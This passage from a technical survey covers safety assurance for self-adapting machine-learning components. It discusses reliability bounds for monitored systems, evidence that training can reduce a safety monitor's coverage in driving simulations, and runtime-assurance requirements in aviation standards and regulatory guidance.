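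3. B's imperfection is a fact about its design, not about a particular demand, so it does not affect the probability that A fails on this one.
4. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

If A is 0.999 reliable and B has a 0.999 probability of perfection, the system is at least 0.999999 reliable. The two 0.999 figures mean different things. Rushby explains that a system with 0.999 reliability can be expected to fail once in 1,000 demands, whereas only one of 1,000 systems that each have a 0.999 probability of perfection can be expected ever to fail.

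### What remains when the component changes

Evidence for p_A comes mainly from testing the component on randomly chosen, realistic demands. Littlewood and Rushby consider this feasible for failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000. But each update to the component makes the test results out of date.

Learning can also undermine the third step of the argument. A component (A) that learns to avoid takeovers may drift into unsafe behavior that an imperfect monitor (B) doesn't detect, so B's imperfection makes A's failure more likely.

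The cautious response is to set p_A to 1. The bound is then p_B alone, so the guaranteed reliability in the example falls from 0.999999 to 0.999, and the assurance case depends entirely on the protective parts.

A 0.999 probability that the protective parts are perfect is a stronger claim than a reliability of 0.999 per demand. With one demand a day, a system with that reliability would fail three or four times on average over ten years. The protective parts would have at most a 0.1% chance of failing even once in that time. But every copy of a design shares its faults, so a manufacturer faces a one-in-1,000 chance that the whole fleet is imperfect.

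In a Simplex system, B consists of the monitor, the switch and the fallback. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, the chance that B is imperfect may be as high as three in 1,000. A claim of perfection is also harder to defend for a fallback that must keep an aircraft flying than for a circuit that only has to shut down a reactor.

### Faults that affect both channels

The product p_A × p_B leaves out causes that could defeat both channels, such as a faulty shared sensor or a mistaken safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for these, C, which gives an approximate bound of

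C + p_A × p_B.

In their example, C is 0.00001, p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01. The table shows what happens to the bound when p_A becomes 1:

| | C | p_A | p_B | Bound on failure per demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed component | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| Changing component | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01001 |
| Changing component, stronger protection | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 |

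Dropping the claim about the component raises the bound about 500-fold. Even with the smallest p_B they suggest is credible (last row), the bound is more than five times that of the fixed component.

C also has to account for links between an assessor's doubts about A and B. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less too. The product rule does not solve this problem, and Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues continue to work on it in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

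Littlewood and Rushby use a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 to illustrate common-cause failure. Two engines flamed out over Europe although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel pumps, and both had faults. The system chose the one it rated healthier, but that computer could not send commands to the pumps. A separate unit could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The same mistaken health rating therefore left the faulty computer in charge and blocked the independent warning.

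They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have raised an alarm much earlier. A label-free monitor for a classifier has a weakness similar to the A340's, because it uses the adapted model's own uncertainty to detect whether that model is failing.

### When learning weakens the monitor

Engineers often describe an imperfect monitor by its coverage, the share of dangerous situations that it detects and resolves. They then estimate the accident rate as

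rate of dangerous situations × (1 − coverage).

If the monitor's coverage stayed constant, one measurement would hold for every later version of the component. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this assumption in a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive and saved five versions at successive stages of training. All five ran with the same monitor, which used a laser scanner and conventional software to track obstacles and braked when one was too close for the car's speed.

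They drove each version through 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 routes with four traffic levels and four random variations. Each run ended at the destination or in a crash. They then replayed the runs with the monitor's brakes enabled for the last two seconds before each crash, to see which crashes braking would have prevented.

Between the second and fifth versions, the network improved at every traffic level, but the complete vehicle got worse at every level:

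| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, version 2 → 5 | Coverage, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

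With twice as many vehicles, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. Coverage would have had to stay above 66% for the vehicle not to get worse.

Suppose a monitor resolves 95% of dangerous approaches to stationary obstacles but only 40% of cases where another car cuts in. An early controller gets into 90 dangerous approaches and 10 cut-ins, and the monitor misses 10.5 of these 100 situations on average. After more training, the controller gets into only 10 dangerous approaches but 20 cut-ins. The total has fallen by 70%, yet the monitor now misses 12.5 on average because most of the remaining situations are cut-ins, which it handles badly.

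Terrosi and colleagues present their results as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. They tested one training run of a very immature driver, and even version 5 crashed about once every two to three and a half kilometres without the monitor. With the monitor, version 5 was still safer than version 1.

The monitor also could not cause accidents in the tests, because it could not brake earlier in a run. It raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps. At ten steps per second, that averages one every 10 to 25 seconds, which would make the claim about tolerable takeovers hard to defend.

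### What coverage measured before deployment is worth

A coverage figure describes a monitor paired with a particular version of the component. Using version 2's coverage for version 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the traffic levels, which is 39% below the measured rate of 0.174. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to assess the component and the monitor together after every change, which is impractical if the component changes every few seconds.

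Popov and Strigini had already explained the problem mathematically in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (2010). In one example, a checker rejects results above 1 from a program that calculates sines. It detects every error if a faulty program always returns 1.3, but none if the program returns 0.2 when the answer is 0.9. The checker's coverage can therefore take any value from 0 to 1 when the program changes.

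They also point out that improving a component is sure not to make the system worse only if the change corrects some failures without introducing new ones. Nobody can establish this for each update of a neural network that adapts without labels.

The best available reply is a monitor whose coverage does not depend on the component. Popov and Strigini distinguish partial checkers, which miss some errors by design, from complete checkers, whose specification includes every error. The monitor in the driving simulations was partial. A verified safety envelope comes closer to a complete checker, because the learner may change which commands it proposes but not which ones the monitor should block.

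This reply works only while the proof's assumptions hold, and learning can change how often they fail. A component that discovers a faster route over gravel might send no forbidden commands but spend more time on a surface where the assumed braking figure is wrong. Engineers can limit this risk by restricting where the component may operate and monitoring the assumptions directly. No complete checker is available for dangers the system must recognise in camera images.

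### A controller and a classifier compared

The six claims work out very differently for a controller with a verified envelope and a classifier whose only fallback is its source model:

| Claim | Controller with a verified envelope | Classifier with only a source model |
|---|---|---|
| The envelope covers every hazard | Holds for hazards that engineers can express as limits on measured quantities | Fails, because the system cannot measure whether an answer is wrong |
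| The monitor detects trouble in time | Holds for any command, if the plant model and sensors are right | Fails, because label-free alarms have no limit on missed or late detection |
| The switch works | Engineers can prove and test it | Engineers can prove and test it |
| The fallback is safe | Holds under the conditions of the proof | Fails on shifted data, where nobody has tested the source model |
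| Adaptation cannot alter the protection | Holds if the protective parts are isolated | Holds for the stored source model, but not for an alarm that uses the adapted model's outputs |
| Takeovers are tolerable | Requires trials or an enforced limit | Requires trials, and a user who can tolerate the source model's errors |

The controller's assurance case is conditional, but its evidence for safety does not depend on the learned parameters. ASTM F3269, an aviation standard for runtime assurance, relies on a similar separation between complex functions and the components that bound them. The classifier's case lacks a timely alarm and a safe state to enter after one, and better evidence about the switch cannot make up for the lack of either.

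Engineers could make a weaker claim for the classifier, for example that its average error rate stays within a tolerance, and support it with regularly collected labels. That might be enough for sorting photographs. For a vehicle, they could put the classifier inside a larger system whose envelope does not depend on the classifier's output. For example, a warehouse robot that stops for anything its laser scanner detects can use an adaptive classifier to choose efficient routes, and the classifier's mistakes will delay the robot without making it less safe.

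### Updating the case during operation

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes managed by people. Unsupervised adaptation breaks all three assumptions. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reviews methods that instead strengthen or weaken an assurance argument as operational evidence arrives.

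*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* shows how such an update can work. It divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. From r observations that support the claim and s that contradict it,

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The example is a network that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Engineers can add uncertainty if they doubt the test data. In operation, a monitor checks what share of nearby cones the network misses in each frame. Confidence rises gradually while this share stays below a threshold and drops immediately when the share exceeds it.

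This method has two problems for an adaptive classifier. First, the monitor needs to know the true number of cones. The demonstration took this from a simulator, but a deployed vehicle without labels has no such source. Second, the observations must all concern the same component. If the classifier updates itself after every 32 images, and engineers count only evidence about the current version, even 32 correct answers give a belief of just 0.94. Reaching 0.999 would take 1,998 correct answers in a row without an update. Counting older evidence raises the figure, but this assumes that earlier versions were no better than the current one.

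Updating the case also does not give the system a safe response if confidence in the classifier collapses. The system can still only fall back on the source model. Zheng and colleagues list certification over a system's whole life among the open research challenges.

The controller's case benefits more, because its assumptions concern physical quantities that the system can measure without labels. A vehicle can record how quickly it slowed when it braked, how far its motion differed from the plant model's predictions, and how much distance remained after each takeover. The braking and prediction-error records stay relevant when the learned component changes, because they describe the vehicle. However, thousands of uneventful hours on dry roads could raise confidence in the assumed deceleration without ever testing it in the rain.

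## What standards and aviation guidance require

An assurance case still has to persuade a regulator, and aviation regulators normally expect design-time assurance, in which developers specify and verify everything in advance. Self-adapting components do not fit this process. The rigour required depends on the development assurance level, which runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no effect on safety.

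*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), a 2021 standard from the international standards body ASTM, offers another route. It is intended mainly for unmanned aircraft and applies to any "complex function", meaning one that has not gone through accepted assurance practices. Examples include machine learning, off-the-shelf software and a human pilot.

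### Thresholds, bounds and coverage

F3269-21 distinguishes two limits. The aircraft is safe within the predefined bounds, and crossing them counts as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system. The trigger threshold lies inside the bounds, and crossing it starts a takeover. In the earlier braking example, the threshold is at the takeover distance and the bound is at the obstacle. The designer must quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, such as the 0.3 seconds for detection and switching in that example.

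The designer must also calculate the system's coverage, which is the set of operating conditions in which both the monitor and the fallback work:

coverage = (conditions covered by at least one fallback) ∩ (conditions covered by at least one monitor).

Suppose engineers have verified a drone's emergency landing in winds of up to 12 metres per second and its monitor at heights above 20 metres. The complex function may then fly the drone only within that wind limit and above that height. Under the same rule, a vehicle may not use its adaptive component in the rain if engineers have verified its fallback only on dry roads.

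### What each part must do

F3269-21 divides the protection into four parts: the input manager, safety monitor, switch and recovery function. The recovery function is the fallback controller.

| Part | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Check that unassured data are valid and within range; check all data for consistency with known behaviour; report the accuracy, precision, update rate and delay of what it passes on |
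| Safety monitor | Continuously watch the complex function's output, the system's output or the aircraft's behaviour; detect that the aircraft will leave its safe state; select exactly one source of commands at a time |
| Switch | Take instructions only from the monitor; pass on commands only from the selected source |
| Recovery function | Use only checked data; have an output ready when the monitor selects it; keep the system within the predefined bounds |

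The input manager extends the three-part Simplex architecture. It addresses the assumption that inputs are correct, which Rushby exposed with a model checker, but a faulty shared sensor can still give consistent readings.

The designer must also prevent harmful jolts when control changes hands, as the NF-15B's engineers did. F3269-21 uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It only recommends that the designer set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent frequent switching, so a system could meet every mandatory requirement and still fail the earlier claim that takeovers are tolerable. The provision that the fallback signal the monitor when it cannot produce an output also uses "should", although it appears in the list of requirements.

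The monitor must be able to return control to the complex function. In the standard's example, it does so when the function's output comes back within the trigger threshold. This tests only the current output. The standard does not require retesting parameters that changed during the takeover, so a designer who wants the stricter return conditions discussed earlier has to add them.

Under *ASTM F3269*, the protective parts must meet the assurance level that the complex function's job would require. If a learned controller does a level A job, its monitor, switch and fallback must all meet level A.

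### The appendix on adaptive flight control

The standard's appendices are not mandatory. One of them concerns a neural network that adapts while it flies an unmanned aircraft. That appendix has separate parts for flights within and beyond the operator's sight.

The example Nagarajan and colleagues describe comes from about two decades of flights with an experimental aircraft. The controller tracks the aircraft's motion in all six degrees of freedom, three of position and three of rotation. Engineers designed it around a mathematical model of the aircraft, and a multi-layer neural network learns how the real aircraft's dynamics differ from that model. As on the NF-15B, the network corrects a conventional design instead of learning to fly from scratch.

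The fallback is a human safety pilot, who takes over when the aircraft behaves badly. This is common in test programmes for autonomous vehicles, and it has an advantage over a frozen controller because a person can respond to damage that nobody modelled. But a person may need two seconds to notice and react to a problem, whereas the NF-15B's floating limiter disengaged a faulty network within a quarter of a second. Beyond visual range, the pilot also depends on a radio link and the aircraft's sensors, so a fault in either could disable both the monitor and the fallback.

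F3269-21 requires an assured fallback, and a person may not qualify. In another appendix, on a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, the pilot is the unassured function and an autopilot is the fallback because, according to the appendix, a pilot's licence does not fully address human failures such as disorientation. The same objection applies to a safety pilot. The safety-pilot example therefore shows how to supervise an adaptive controller during tests, but it only weakly supports unsupervised adaptation in routine service.

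An example from Mike Vukas, a software specialist at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), comes closer to that. In it, an autopilot improves its flying by learning online. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, an automatic recovery function takes over. The pilot is a second backup and can disengage the autopilot or take the controls directly.

### What an approval would cover

The monitored fallback therefore makes learning in service possible under F3269-21. But an approval on this basis would cover the limits on the component, not how it learns. Nagarajan and colleagues warn that readers can easily mistake runtime assurance for a way to certify complex flight controllers, when it makes the operation safe by bounding them.

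*Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) cites FAA guidance on an aircraft that normally uses electronic brakes because they perform better than its mechanical backup. Only the mechanical backup meets all the safety requirements. For certification, the mechanical brakes are the primary system, even though pilots seldom use them.

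An adaptive controller could fly an aircraft nearly all the time while the regulator's approval depended on a fallback that almost never ran. The approval would give no assurance that the controller learns anything useful, or that its tenth version flies as well as its first. It would also stop applying wherever the fallback was no longer adequate.

### NASA's comparison with ordinary assurance

Peterson and colleagues, contractors on a study funded jointly by NASA and the FAA, compared the two routes for the automatic landing function of a notional electric aircraft. The aircraft takes off and lands vertically and is based on a reference design from Uber.

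Developers would ordinarily validate and verify the complex landing software at the high level its job demands. With runtime assurance, that software would need only a low level of validation and verification, but simpler control software, a monitor and a switch would need the high level. The engineers would also have to define and justify the boundaries that trigger a takeover. One hazard near those boundaries was vortex ring state, in which a descending rotor sinks into its own disturbed air. The study used an ellipsoid to approximate the region where this happens.

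Peterson and colleagues then counted the assurance activities for each route. Both needed 110 at the level of the aircraft and its systems. The software activities differed slightly:

| Certification criteria | Ordinary assurance | Runtime assurance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small aeroplanes | 880 | 848 | 3.6% |
| Higher confidence, as for rotorcraft | 1,024 | 983 | 4.0% |

These savings are small, and a count of activities does not measure the work involved. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that defining the boundaries would take substantial effort and recommend a further study to find out how much. They also call for ways to validate that the boundaries are right for the vehicle. If defining and validating the boundaries took more effort than the 32 or 41 activities saved, the first version would take more work with runtime assurance than without it.

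The larger benefit comes with later updates, because developers can revise the landing software at its low assurance level without verifying the monitor again. In one hypothetical case, this cut the number of activities by up to a factor of seven. Sha and colleagues wanted this benefit when they designed Simplex for software upgrades. However, developers would still have checked the new versions in the study, if less rigorously, so the count does not cover a component that updates itself with no checks.

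The case also shows how a fallback can limit what an approval allows. The study assumed highly trained pilots, so the simpler control software was a safe fallback. Companies would eventually want to employ pilots with little training, who could not safely take over with so little automation. Peterson and colleagues suggest that data from the early flights could then help certify the automatic software as a primary system. The software would then need the high assurance level that the fallback had let developers avoid. For a self-adapting component, those data would be much weaker evidence because they would describe many versions.

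### Brat and Pai's recommendations to the FAA

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), from NASA's Ames Research Center, makes preliminary recommendations to inform the FAA and industry standards bodies. The recommendations mostly agree with F3269-21. Under them, the protective parts need assurance that matches the severity of the worst outcome they are meant to prevent, and at least as much assurance as the function they monitor.

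Several recommendations address weaknesses discussed earlier:

- Engineers should identify hazards that the monitor itself could create, and include them in the safety analysis.
- Conditions that make the monitored function fail must not disable the monitor or the fallback.
- The fallback must be safe from any state the system could be in when the monitor detects a violation.
- Engineers must verify that the conditions they assumed for the monitor and the fallback match the conditions of actual use.
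- The system must record monitoring data for later analysis.

A frozen source model may not meet the requirement that the fallback keep working under the conditions that make the monitored function fail, because shifted inputs can cause both the source model and the adapted model to fail. A verified braking controller is more likely to meet it, because a perception failure does not affect the brakes. However, rain could cause the perception failure and also weaken the brakes.

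Brat and Pai also suggest that more false alarms may be tolerable when the monitor's function is more critical. This is reasonable only if the takeovers those false alarms trigger do little harm.

Brat and Pai disagree with F3269-21 mainly over the monitored function. The standard allows a function that has not gone through ordinary assurance, but they hold that developers must still assure the function when they use runtime assurance. They argue that developers must demonstrate the safety of the integrated system, and that a well-assured function adds a layer of defence against unforeseen interactions. They also cite the standard's recommendation that designers not use runtime assurance to make up for a poor complex function. They argue, in effect, that nobody could judge whether a function is poor without assurance objectives for it.

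They do not specifically discuss learning in service, but their position makes it much harder to approve, because developers would need current evidence about the component itself as well as a fallback. The driving simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, in which training made an unchanged monitor less effective, give this position some support. The position is weaker for a controller with a verified envelope, because the safety claim does not depend on the component's quality.

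### The European regulator's guidance

The *Concept Paper* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives guidance on machine learning. Issue 02, from March 2024, mainly covers supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled data, and sets some first objectives for training on unlabelled data. Both categories describe training before approval, so accepting a model trained on unlabelled data does not mean letting it retrain itself in flight. The paper's statement of scope makes no provision for in-flight retraining.

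The central requirement of EASA's learning assurance also fits unsupervised adaptation poorly. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the resulting component meets its requirements. When a component updates itself without review, nobody finds or corrects those errors.

A monitored fallback does little to relax the requirements in Issue 02. EASA will at first accept supervised learning only in items below assurance level B, and training on unlabelled data only at level D. It cites limited operational experience and a lack of mature ways to meet some of the most demanding objectives. It also allows no reduction in assurance level for items inside a machine-learning constituent, the package that contains the model and its supporting software. A fallback in the same package therefore cannot justify a lower level for the model. The wording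 leaves open whether a fallback elsewhere in the aircraft could do so.

EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Approval of a controller trained by reinforcement learning would still not cover one that keeps learning in service, like the walking robot of Cao and colleagues. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the proposal's opening chapters, describes an independent "operational oversight system" that would replace a human monitor. This resembles a runtime monitor, but supervising a system's actions does not establish that the system is allowed to change its own parameters.

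In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still listed Issue 03 as proposed. The paper names configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version of a system is in use, as an element of AI assurance. An adaptive component could meet such a requirement only if it logged every change to its parameters. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications to align aviation with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, and expects them to maintain the current level of safety.

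### The joint machine-learning standard

The clearest exclusion of learning in service is in ARP6983/ED-324, a draft standard from the engineering standards body SAE International and its European aviation counterpart, EUROCAE. According to slides on the seventh draft, the first issue covers only "non-adaptive" machine learning trained in supervised mode, at level C or below (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). Adding a fallback would not bring a model that learns in service into scope, because the restriction applies to the kind of model and not to the system around it.

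EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) listed ED-324 as still under development. According to EUROCAE's programme listing, the joint working group is due to complete an analysis in June 2027 of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning. That analysis may cover only controllers that stop learning before they enter service.

Because this standard excludes adaptive components, their developers have no agreed method for showing that the learning itself is sound, though the exclusion does not forbid such components. A developer could instead follow F3269-21 and ask a regulator to approve the bounded function. In the United States, the FAA has chosen to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules, so the first approvals would probably depend on the details of each aircraft and its fallback. Outside aviation, a developer would need to check what the functional-safety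 standards for that industry require, such as those ISO and IEC publish for road vehicles and machinery.
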